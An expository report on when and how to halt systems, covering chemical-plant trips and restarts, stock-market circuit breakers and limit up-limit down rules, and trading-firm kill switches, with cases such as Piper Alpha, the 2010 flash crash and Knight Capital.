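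The first-out record shows the first measurement to cross a limit, which may not be the first thing to go wrong. If a pump fails and nothing measures the water flow, the first-out alarm will be high temperature, and someone still has to find the failed pump. Two alarms that arrive almost together may also appear in the wrong order if the system checks its sensors only a few times a second.

US rules put less weight on diagnosis before a restart than one might expect. OSHA requires a safety review before start-up only for new and modified facilities, according to *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals*, a summary by the Teamsters union. Restarting unchanged equipment after a trip requires a written procedure, which EPA also requires, but not that review. Companies must begin investigating any incident that could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release within 48 hours,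 but the rule does not require them to wait for the findings before restarting.

Delays in restarting a plant are costly because a stopped plant earns nothing. The Piper Alpha disaster began with an attempt to restart after a trip. At about 21:45, a pump that handled condensate, a flammable liquid separated from the gas, shut down and would not restart. The inquiry believed that the operators then turned to the spare pump, not knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its relief valve. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Piper Alpha case history*, the valve work had its own permit and nobody mentioned it at the shift handover. The explosion came within about 15 minutes of the trip. Rae, a former Piper Alpha worker whose account the National Academies published, said that the platform normally shut down for three to six weeks in summer for this kind of valve work,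 but that in 1988 demand and cash flow were too high for Occidental to consider it.

Start-up is also dangerous, so a false stop in a plant creates a safety risk as well as losing production. In 2005 operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation column while restarting it after maintenance, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. *Rammebetingelser som bakenforliggende faktorer for ulykker*, a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, notes that a monitoring system had stored records of exceeded operating limits, but nobody had activated the function that reported them to managers.

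The 2017 Triton attack showed that a trip can have a hostile cause. Investigators found the Triton malware in a petrochemical plant, which press reports place in Saudi Arabia. According to Perez, it was built to reprogram the safety controllers, the computers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. It was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. The security firm FireEye reported that the controllers had entered a "failed safe state", which halted the process. The United States later sanctioned a Russian government research institute that it linked to the malware, though no court has ruled on who was responsible.

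The attack also shows that the voting calculation leaves out deliberate common-cause failures. Adding identical safety controllers doesn't protect against someone who can rewrite the software on all of them. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 already required companies to assess the security of their safety systems.

According to press accounts, the plant had tripped in June 2017, about two months before the shutdown that exposed the malware. Staff blamed an equipment fault and restarted the plant with the intruders still in the network. If those accounts are right, the plant ran for two months with a safety system that its operators could not trust. A deeper search in June might still have missed the malware, since engineers looking for a broken part would not necessarily have checked for altered software. Even so, a plant should record a trip that nobody can explain as unexplained, not as a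 false stop.

The rule p × H > C gives a rough guide to how long to search for the cause of a trip before restarting. Suppose one unexplained trip in 200 involves a hidden danger that would later cause £100 million of harm, and another day's search would find it. Restarting at once then has an expected loss of £500,000, so the search is worthwhile if a day's lost production costs less than that.

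## Trading halts of fixed length, from 1987

Stock exchanges rely mainly on trading halts that expire automatically, most of which last between five seconds and fifteen minutes. An exchange can't stay closed until someone finds the cause of the problem, as a chemical plant can, because people who need to sell can't do so in the meantime and there is no broken equipment for engineers to find.

### After Black Monday

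On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall. Some of the selling came from *portfolio insurance*, a strategy in which funds tried to limit their losses by selling more stock-index futures (contracts whose value follows a share index) as prices fell. These sales pushed prices lower, which triggered more sales, so funds that were each following their own rules together formed something close to a runaway system.

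A presidential task force proposed circuit breakers for the whole market. In October 1988 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, approved a one-hour trading halt if the Dow fell 250 points and a two-hour halt if it fell 400. *Critical Market Crashes* explains the reasoning. A halt gives brokers time to reach their clients, take new instructions and collect *margin*, the deposit that traders put up against losses. It also reminds investors that a market can absorb only so much one-sided selling. But during a halt, some traders cannot sell when they need to, and nobody can see what shares are worth.

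A time limit keeps that drawback small. After Black Monday, Hong Kong's exchange closed for the remaining four days of the week. When it reopened, its main index fell 33% in one day. The index was partly catching up with falls elsewhere, but many investors had also spent four days owing money that they could not raise by selling shares.

The US breakers first fired on 27 October 1997. By then the exchanges had raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points, but share prices had risen much faster, so the first trigger was only 4.5% of the Dow, down from about 12% in 1988, when it was 250 points. Trading stopped at 2:36 pm for half an hour. After it resumed, prices fell quickly, and the Dow reached the second trigger at 3:30, closing the market for the day. The next day the Dow regained more than half of the loss, which suggests that the halt was a false stop. In 1998 the exchanges replaced the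 point triggers with falls of 10%, 20% and 30%.

### Market-wide halts today

The current rules date from 2012. An advisory committee had recommended using the broader S&P 500 index, changing the percentages, shortening the halts and letting them start later in the day (Federal Register, 2011). The exchanges adopted the new rules as a pilot (Federal Register, 2020), and the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) made them permanent.

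| Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous close | Between 9:30 am and 3:25 pm | After 3:25 pm |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% (Level 2) | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% (Level 3) | Closed for the day | Closed for the day |

If the index closed at 6,000 yesterday, the triggers today are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day, so an index that hovers around 5,580 does not stop the market repeatedly. A halt that began after 3:25 would leave little time for the closing auction, which sets the prices that funds use to value their holdings.

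NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) explains the halts are for price falls severe enough to exhaust *liquidity*, the supply of people willing to trade near the current price. The halts apply to every US stock and options exchange at once, because otherwise sellers would take their orders to whichever exchange was still open.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 share prices were already falling because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 pm a fund manager began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by the futures and stock market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, the manager used an algorithm set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms bought many of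 the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard called *stop logic* on CME Group's futures exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Investors place stop-loss orders in advance to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. If these orders would trigger one another and carry the price outside a preset range, the exchange stops matching trades. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause (IFM, 2011).

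Within three minutes of trading reopening at 1,056.75, the price had risen nearly 4% to 1,097, according to Duffy's Senate testimony for CME (2010). CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the recovery. The company had an interest in saying so, but the price turned within seconds of the pause, and the regulators also found that selling pressure eased and buyers returned. Trading software can submit new orders in five seconds, but most people need longer to make a decision. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

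The fund's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, while the market was rising. CME had halted the market but not the firm whose orders had strained it. Stopping that firm would have required a kill switch on its orders.

The pause also covered only futures. On the stock exchanges, the Dow kept falling until 2:47 pm, when it stood 9.16% below the previous day's close. The SEC's chair told Congress that this drop was too small to trigger a market-wide halt (Schapiro 2010, *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*). Even a 10% fall would not have triggered one, because the rules at the time allowed no Level 1 halt after 2:30 pm.

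Individual shares fell much further. Procter & Gamble lost about 37%, and one stock that had opened above $40 traded at one cent. Most buyers had withdrawn, and some sellers had placed market orders, which execute at whatever price is available. The only bids left were *stub quotes*, token bids of a penny or so that dealers post without expecting anyone to accept them.

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had its own way of slowing trade in a falling stock, but other exchanges kept trading at full speed. Schapiro told Congress that some people blamed this mismatch for driving orders to thinner markets, while others believed the slowdown had attracted buyers.

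### Deciding which trades to cancel

After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. Truststreet's *The 2010 flash crash* (2018), which quotes the official report, puts the total at more than 20,000 trades in 5.5 million shares, almost two-thirds of which had sold for less than a dollar each.

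Suppose a stock was worth $40 at 2:40. An investor who sold it at $16, exactly 60% down, would have got her shares back, while one who sold at $16.50 would have lost $23.50 a share. The exchanges' rules already allowed them to cancel trades much closer to the normal price, in some cases only 3% away, but also let them choose a higher threshold. They chose 60% after the crash, when it was possible to work out who would gain and who would lose. In the Federal Register (2010), the SEC criticised the process for not being clear or transparent enough. BATS, one of the exchanges, said the announcement had been slow because the exchanges needed time to agree on a percentage.

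Cancelling more trades would have hurt other people. Suppose a trader bought the stock at $16 and immediately sold it on another exchange for $35. If the exchanges cancelled his purchase but not his sale, he would owe shares he didn't have, and buying them at $40 would lose him $5 a share. The exchanges later proposed clearer cancellation rules, and four of the nine commenters wanted exchanges to correct the price of a bad trade instead of cancelling it, so that traders would not suddenly lose one half of a balanced position. The advisory committee argued in a letter published by the CFTC that unclear cancellation rules also make a crash worse, because traders who don't know whether their trades will stand may stop trading or sell everything.

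The SEC approved fixed thresholds for canceling trades in September 2010. If an event affected 20 or more stocks that had no pause of their own, exchanges would cancel trades at least 30% away from a reference price. For five to 19 stocks, the threshold was 10%. One commenter pointed out that a trader could exploit this by causing a bad trade in one extra stock, which might move an event from the 10% rule to the 30% rule. Others argued that exchanges should prevent bad trades in the first place.

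### A moving price limit for each stock

The first attempt at prevention, in June 2010, was a rule that paused trading in any S&P 500 stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes. Completed trades triggered the pause, so one mistaken trade could halt a stock that was otherwise trading normally. Within a week, a few erroneous trades at about twice the market price had halted shares in the Washington Post Company.

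*Limit up-limit down*, which replaced this rule from 2013, blocks trades outside a price band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes, as StoneX's *Trading halts* explains. According to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*, the band is 5% either side for the largest stocks and 10% for most others. Very cheap stocks have wider bands, and many bands double shortly before the close. They also doubled after the opening until the exchanges ended this in 2020.

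The rule would work as follows for a large company whose shares have averaged $40:

1. The band runs from $38 to $42, and no exchange may execute a trade outside it.
2. A wave of sell orders uses up all the bids down to $38. The remaining sellers can offer their shares at $38 but no lower.
3. Buyers have 15 seconds to take those shares. If they do, trading continues.
4. If they do not, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause, which applies everywhere.
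5. The stock reopens through an auction.

Tapeboard's *What is a trading halt*, a glossary for traders, gives the same 15-second wait and five-minute halt. The wait distinguishes a brief shortage of buyers from a lasting one, which prevents many unnecessary halts.

During the pause, the exchange collects orders for the auction and looks for the single price at which the most shares can trade. Suppose sellers offer 10,000 shares at any price, 4,000 more at $38.50 or above, and 6,000 more at $39 or above. Buyers want 5,000 shares at up to $39.50, 7,000 at up to $39, and 9,000 at up to $38.

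| Price | Shares for sale | Shares wanted | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $38.00 | 10,000 | 21,000 | 10,000 |
| $38.50 | 14,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| $39.00 | 20,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |

Prices of $38.50 and $39 both produce 12,000 trades, but $38.50 leaves fewer shares unsold, so the stock reopens at the lower price. An auction lets all the buyers who arrived during the five minutes compete at once. Ordinary trading matches orders one at a time, so a large seller can exhaust the bids before new buyers notice.

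The exchange extends the halt if the auction price would be too low. In this example it will not reopen the stock below $36.10, which is 5% under the $38 limit. If sellers would accept less and there are too few buyers, it waits another five minutes and lowers the floor to $34.20, repeating this if necessary. The halt therefore renews automatically for as long as buyers and sellers remain far apart on price. PolicyRisk's *Nasdaq Adds Price Protections for Stock Trading Halts* describes a 2025 filing that adds price limits to Nasdaq's auctions after other kinds of halt.

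Whether the band triggers a pause depends on how fast the price moves. When a stock falls gradually, its five-minute average falls too and the band moves down with it, so the stock can lose 30% over a morning without a pause. This is deliberate, because a steady fall gives buyers time to respond and may reflect bad news about the company.

### Halt codes

US exchanges publish a reason code for each halt as it begins. Corporate Finance Institute's *Stock halt* and TradingSim's *Stock Halts and Circuit Breaker Halts Explained* list many of Nasdaq's, including these:

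| Code | Reason | What ends the halt |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | The company is about to release important news | Nasdaq sets a time after the release |
| T12 | Nasdaq has asked the company for more information | Nasdaq is satisfied with the answer |
| H10 | The SEC has suspended trading | The SEC's order expires |
| LUDP | The stock reached the limit of its price band | Five minutes pass and the auction succeeds |
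| MWC1 | The S&P 500 has fallen 7% | Fifteen minutes pass |

The code gives a trader a good idea of how long to wait. A broker who sees LUDP can tell a client that trading may resume in minutes, whereas a T12 halt has no timer and can last for weeks. T12 is a latched stop, suited to cases where Nasdaq has a specific question to answer. Money Crashers gives the example of DryShips, a shipping company whose shares rose more than tenfold within days in 2016, after which Nasdaq halted trading in them until the company supplied more information.

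A Nasdaq filing published by the SEC separates regulatory halts, which every exchange must observe, from operational halts, which an exchange applies only to its own trading when its systems have a problem. During an operational halt, investors can still trade the stock on other exchanges.

The codes also let analysts study halts later. The *US Equity Trading Halts Guide* (2025) describes a commercial dataset that combines halts from all US stock exchanges, with the reason code, start time and resumption time of each. Analysts can use it to measure how often each kind of halt occurs and how long it lasts. But LUDP, like a plant's first-out alarm, shows only that a limit was reached. The price could have moved because of a takeover rumour, a typing mistake or a faulty algorithm.

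Longer trading hours will create new reasons to halt. In a 2026 notice reproduced by Bureauify, Nasdaq says it expects to begin trading 23 hours a day, five days a week, later in the year. One reason to halt will be reverse splits, in which a company merges, say, every ten of its shares into one and the price should rise tenfold. Brokers currently update their systems while the market is closed, and with only a one-hour break, some might still be using the old price when trading resumes. Nasdaq already has a special halt for reverse splits and wants to extend the approach to other corporate changes.

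### The SEC's ten-day limit

The SEC can suspend trading in a security for up to ten business days, without notice or a hearing, if it believes the public interest and the protection of investors require it. It mostly uses this power on small companies that have published doubtful claims or failed to file their accounts. It can also suspend all trading on an exchange for up to 90 days, unless the President disapproves.

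For years the SEC acted as if it could renew a single-stock suspension when it reached its time limit. On 29 April 1975 it suspended trading in Canadian Javelin because Canadian police were investigating suspected manipulation of the company's stock. It issued a new order each time the last one expired, 37 in all, until 2 May 1976. Samuel Sloan, who owned 13 shares and argued his own case, challenged the orders.

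In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the SEC may not suspend trading in a stock beyond the statutory ten days on the basis of a single set of circumstances, even if it checks every ten days that the danger remains. The justices pointed out that other parts of the same law require notice and a hearing before the SEC imposes longer restrictions. They read the ten days as time for the SEC to prepare those restrictions or seek a court injunction. A newly discovered scheme could justify a new suspension. The SEC claimed three separate reasons for the Canadian Javelin orders, but the court observed that 34 orders would still lack one.

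The SEC also argued that the court should not decide the case, since no suspension was still in force and the record did not show that Sloan would face another. Accepting this argument would have made short suspensions almost impossible to challenge, because each would expire before a court could hear the case. The justices ruled anyway because the same thing could easily happen again.

Justice Blackmun agreed with the U.S. Supreme Court's result but would have allowed a few renewals in an emergency, for example if the SEC could not warn the public about a manipulation within ten days. He objected that almost none of the 37 orders included a finding of an emergency. Congress later gave the SEC a separate power to issue emergency orders when markets are seriously disrupted. These orders can last ten business days, or up to 30 calendar days if the SEC finds that the emergency continues. In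 September 2008, the SEC used this power to stop traders from selling borrowed shares of financial companies, a practice called short selling.

Trading does not always resume when a suspension ends. If a stock trades outside the exchanges, brokers generally may not advertise prices for it again until up-to-date information about the company is public and one of them has passed a regulatory check. A timed halt in these stocks can therefore work like a latched stop.

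### Do halts calm markets?

The effect of a halt is difficult to measure because nobody can observe the same crash without it. *Critical Market Crashes* notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and still suffered some of the largest cumulative losses. Those losses show that breakers do not prevent crashes, but not that breakers make crashes worse, since countries with unstable markets may be more likely to adopt them.

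On the morning of 24 August 2015, limit up-limit down appears to have added to the confusion. The S&P 500 fell about 5% within minutes of the opening, too little for a market-wide halt. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 securities, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like shares. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. With many stocks paused or not yet open, dealers could not tell what the holdings were worth and stayed away. One large fund that tracked the S&P 500 briefly fell more than 20%. Some funds reopened at very low prices, recovered, hit the top of their new price band and were paused again. The exchanges later added the gradually widening price limits to their reopening auctions to prevent this.

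China's experience was worse. On 4 January 2016 its exchanges introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index of large companies fell 5%, and closed the market for the day when it fell 7%. The index reached both triggers on the first day, the second about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening and reached 7% about a minute after the halt ended. Regulators withdrew the rule that night.

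Many observers blamed the *magnet effect*, in which trading speeds up as the price approaches a halt. An investor who must raise cash today might usually spread out his sales to get a better price. Let g be what he expects to gain by waiting, q the probability that a halt will trap him, and L what being trapped would cost. He should sell at once when

q × L > g.

If a seller would gain 20 cents a share by waiting but lose $1 a share if a halt trapped him, he should rush to sell once the chance of a halt exceeds 20%. His sales push the price closer to the trigger, which raises that chance for everyone else. China's triggers were only two percentage points apart, compared with six or seven for the US triggers, so after the first halt investors had good reason to expect a second, much longer one soon.

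But China's shares might have plunged anyway. A temporary ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, and the currency was weakening. After the breaker was removed, the index fell about another 10% by the end of January. The loss of value therefore probably had other causes, but the rapid drop from a 5% loss to a 7% loss looks like the magnet effect.

Theory generally supports the idea. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which investors disagree about a stock's prospects and trade with each other to share risk. In this model, adding a circuit breaker lowers the stock's price, makes it more volatile and increases the chance of reaching the trigger.

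Evidence from real trading is mixed. Most of it comes from daily price limits on single stocks, which forbid trades beyond a set distance from the previous close but let trading continue within it. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2003), Cho, Russell and colleagues found that stock prices in Taiwan accelerated towards the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of the same at the lower one. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) examined detailed trading data for all stocks in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2000 to 2011, where the usual limit was 10%, and found that trading instead cooled as prices neared the limit. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reached the same conclusion using a statistical model of price movements near the limit, and found stronger cooling before falls than before rises. It also mentions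 a study of Tehran's exchange that did find a magnet effect, driven more by institutions than by other investors.

In these studies, acceleration near the limit can look like a magnet effect when it is only momentum. A stock that has fallen 9% is usually under strong selling pressure and may well reach 10% with or without a limit. The Chinese result is harder to attribute to momentum, which would produce the opposite result. Even so, investors facing a limit on one stock can still sell others for cash, which they cannot do during a market-wide halt.

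The current US market-wide rules have had only one real test, in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. Falls in the S&P 500 triggered Level 1 halts four times in eight trading days.

| Date in March 2020 | Halt began | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34 am | 7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35 am | 9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30 am | 12.0% |
| 18 | 12:56 pm | 5.2% |

A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had helped calm the market and done no harm, and its work supported the case for making the rules permanent. The index's decline never reached 13%, as one would hope if the halts worked. But the group's members had helped design the rules they were judging, and the Federal Reserve was announcing large interventions during the same days.

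The first three halts also provide little evidence about the magnet effect, because futures prices had already fallen sharply overnight and the index was down 7% within five minutes of the opening. Only the 18 March halt came in the middle of the day, after a decline slow enough for investors to see it coming, and the index closed that day above the level at which trading had stopped.

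## Kill switches inside trading firms, from 2010

A market-wide halt stops every firm, including those whose systems are working properly. If one firm's software is causing the trouble, stopping only that firm's orders is less disruptive. The stop can last as long as the repair takes, because other investors can still trade. A firm's kill switch is therefore usually latched, like the button on a milling machine.

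### Checks before an order leaves the firm

Only members of an exchange, most of them brokers, can send it orders in their own name. Many US brokers let clients such as hedge funds trade under the broker's identification code, and by 2010 some clients' orders were reaching the exchange without passing through the broker's systems. Traders called this "naked" access. The broker was legally responsible for trades that it might not know about and could not stop.

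The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced Rule 15c3-5, gives an example of the danger. An algorithm malfunctions and sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody notices for two minutes:

1,000 orders × 120 seconds × 300 shares × $20 = $720 million

Under the rule, which took effect in 2011, brokers must check orders before they reach an exchange. Their systems must block any order that would put the firm or a client over a preset credit or capital limit, and any order whose price or size looks like a mistake or that appears to be an accidental duplicate. With narrow exceptions, brokers must control these checks themselves and not rely on a client's assurances. They must review the checks at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify each year that the checks comply with the rule.

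These checks block new orders but leave orders already waiting at an exchange in place, so they are circuit breakers rather than kill switches. Their advantage is that a blocked order never leaves the firm, so it doesn't have to be cancelled or reversed later. The rule is still in force, and the SEC's *Federal Register 60-Day Notice* (2025) covers the paperwork it requires.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

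Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces Knight's collapse to software that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight sent orders to the exchanges through a router called SMARS, which split each large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. An old function in SMARS, Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. From then on, if anyone activated Power Peg, it would keep sending orders after the parent order was full.

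In late July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg. SMARS ran on eight servers, and a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of them. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

| Time on 1 August | What happened |
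|---|---|
| 8:01 am | An internal system starts sending emails that name SMARS and report the error "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 before the market opens. |
| 9:30 am | The market opens. The eighth server sends child orders without stopping, and senior staff see large positions building up in one account. |
| After 9:30 am | Technicians look for the fault while SMARS keeps trading. In one attempt to fix it, they remove the new code from the seven servers that are working correctly. |
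| About 10:15 am | Knight stops sending the orders. |

The emails went to a group of employees, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Removing the new code made the other seven servers malfunction too, because the previous version contained the fault and customers' orders still carried the setting that activated Power Peg. Removing the code was a reasonable guess, since going back to the previous version often fixes a bad software release.

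SMARS made more than four million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of them. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during those 45 minutes and the price moved by more than 10%.

The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, because prices in the rest had not moved by the 30% required under rules adopted after the 2010 flash crash. According to press reports, Goldman Sachs bought most of the unwanted portfolio at a discount. Knight lost over $460 million, needed a rescue by outside investors within days, and merged with another trading firm the following year. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, its first under the market access rule and less than 3% of Knight's loss.

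### Where the 45 minutes went

Dividing the loss by the time gives

$460 million / 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute,

or about $170,000 a second. This is only an average. The faulty trading probably sped up after the failed fix, and Knight's final loss depended on the price at which it could get rid of the shares.

Knight could have detected the fault much sooner, since the first email arrived 89 minutes before the market opened. But senior staff saw the positions as soon as trading began, yet SMARS ran for another 45 minutes, so most of the containment time was spent deciding to stop it. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident, and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Without that guidance, they tried to diagnose the fault before shutting the system down, which is the reverse of the order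 used in a chemical plant.

Knight was losing money so quickly that it made little sense to diagnose the fault before disconnecting SMARS. Suppose disconnecting it for the morning would have cost Knight $5 million in lost business. Five minutes after the opening, Knight could still have avoided about $410 million of the loss, assuming losses accrued at the average rate. Disconnecting SMARS was then worthwhile if the chance of a real fault was above 5/410, or about 1.2%. The chance was far higher, because the staff could see an enormous position that nobody had ordered.

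An automatic limit would have stopped the orders without anyone at Knight having to decide. The account where the positions collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute, so at that rate they would have passed the limit in under a second. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped SMARS after about 41 seconds, with a loss of about $7 million if losses were proportional to position size.

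Knight relied on people watching a screen. The monitoring program displayed positions but not their limits, sent no alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. It also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the controls on that system without checking whether its other systems needed similar protection.

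### Cancelling orders under European rules

The European Union made kill switches compulsory from January 2018 through RTS 6, a technical standard that supplements its main law on financial markets, MiFID II. Article 12, *Kill functionality*, requires an investment firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it uses. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. The United Kingdom kept the article after leaving the EU.

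A firm that knows the source of each order can cancel only those from a faulty algorithm. If it has 20,000 orders waiting and 300 come from that algorithm, it can cancel the 300 and leave the others alone. *RTS 6* (2015), a draft of the standard, treats this knowledge as a condition for an effective kill switch. Knight's staff could not quickly tell where new positions were coming from, because the account where they collected also held positions from other systems.

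Banks often run several trading systems that different teams built at different times, and some asked whether they now had to connect them all to one button. *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), says they don't need to and may combine switches and procedures, provided that a single decision can immediately withdraw all of a firm's orders or any subset of them. A head of trading might therefore give one instruction that several teams carry out.

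This is cheaper than rebuilding every system, but slower than a factory button. If Knight had needed five minutes to telephone the right teams, the delay would have cost about $51 million at its average rate of loss. RTS 6 reduces the risk that nobody can reach the right person by requiring compliance staff either to have access to the kill switch or to be in direct contact at all times with someone who does. Alerts must appear within five seconds of an unusual event. *Surveilling for disorderly trading* (2018), a summary of the rules, lists both the trader in charge and a control team that does not report to the trader.

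A firm's own switch may fail along with the rest of its systems, so a companion standard, RTS 7, gives trading venues one too. As *Surveilling for disorderly trading* explains, venues must limit how many orders a member can send each second and be able to suspend the member and cancel its orders. A venue can use its kill switch when a member cannot delete its own orders and asks for help, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue or a regulator has suspended the member. The venue can therefore act even if the member objects, but it sees only the orders on its own market. A burst of selling that looks like a malfunction may be half of a balanced trade whose other half is on another exchange.

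### Why US futures rules have no detailed kill switch

In 2015 the CFTC, the US futures regulator, proposed similar requirements under the name Regulation AT. Firms that used trading algorithms would have had to limit the size, price and frequency of their orders. They would also have had to be able to disengage an algorithm immediately, cancel some or all of its waiting orders and block new ones. Exchanges and the brokers that clear trades would have had to provide their own controls.

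Supporters wanted a common minimum standard. Exchanges earn fees from the firms whose trading they police, so an exchange that demands expensive controls may lose business to one that does not. Inspectors can also verify that a firm has a working kill switch more easily than they can judge whether its controls are adequate overall.

Opponents argued that the industry already had such controls and that detailed rules would soon be out of date. Small firms worried about the cost. The fiercest dispute was over a proposal to give the CFTC access to firms' source code without a subpoena. Firms feared this could expose their trading strategies. A revised version in 2016 kept a form of this access, and the dispute continued.

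The CFTC abandoned Regulation AT in 2020 and that December adopted three principles for exchanges instead. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, apply its own checks to every electronic order before it trades, and promptly report significant disruptions to the CFTC. The majority said the principles would let controls keep up with technology. Commissioner Rostin Behnam objected that they largely repeated duties exchanges already had.

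The complaint about source code was a good reason to drop that part of the proposal, but a regulator can require a kill switch without reading the algorithm it stops. Knight's experience is also evidence against relying on general standards alone. The SEC's rule required "reasonably designed" controls, and Knight's assessment concluded that it complied. That assessment was mostly an inventory of existing controls and did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. A more detailed rule might have forced Knight to consider this, although firms can also comply with detailed rules mechanically.

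### What stays open after a stop

A kill switch does not reverse trades that have already been made. When Knight disconnected SMARS, the firm still held positions worth $6.65 billion in total. If the shares it owned had fallen by 1% and those it had to buy back had risen by 1%, it would have lost another $66.5 million without placing any more orders. Both moves were likely, since Knight's own trading had pushed many of those prices in the opposite direction.

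A stop can also create a risk. Suppose a firm buys $10 million of shares and is about to sell $10 million of index futures as a *hedge*, a trade that limits its loss if the market falls. If the kill switch fires between the two trades, the firm owns the shares without the hedge, and a 2% fall in their price before somebody completes it costs the firm $200,000.

Something similar happened at Citigroup in London in May 2018, according to *Final Notice* (2024), a penalty decision by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. To transfer a client's holding from another bank, Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange's size limit worked as intended and blocked both orders. Staff divided the purchase into smaller orders and bought 2 million shares, but noticed only after the closing auction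 that the exchange had also rejected the sale. With no matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

A kill switch could also close the firm's positions, but this means sending many new orders just after the firm has found that it cannot trust its software. Selling $3.5 billion of shares quickly would also push their prices down. Another design blocks only orders that increase the firm's risk and lets hedges through. That works if the software has an accurate record of the firm's position, which Knight's monitoring program did not have on the morning of the failure. It is safer for a person to take over the hedging on a separate system, or through another broker, using an independent record of what the firm holds.

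A kill switch can also hurt other traders. Some firms continuously offer to buy and sell, and if one of them cancels all its orders at once, sellers may find few bids left, as they did in the 2010 flash crash. This is presumably why ESMA suggests "adequate and gradual procedures" for a firm's top-level kill button, even though the firm must be able to withdraw all its orders immediately. A firm can reconcile the two by deciding in advance which faults call for stopping one algorithm, one desk, or all trading.

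### Citigroup's London error, 2 May 2022

Four years after the lopsided share purchase, a much larger mistaken order at Citigroup passed many safeguards. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK markets, describes a trader who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. At 8:54 am, the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600.

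A missing price feed hid the mistake. The software substituted a price of −1, so the field the trader checked showed −58 million, which looked right. The next screen listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that the system allowed a trader to override, then accepted a final confirmation that showed a total of about $196 billion.

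| Stage | Value of the shares |
|---|---|
| What the trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| What the trader entered | $444 billion |
| After blocks that the trader could not override | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Left after the algorithm's own suspensions | $24.6 billion |
| Actually sold | $1.4 billion |

The safeguards blocked or suspended most of the order, and the algorithm limited the sales further by spreading them over the day. But it still sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times what the trader had intended. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

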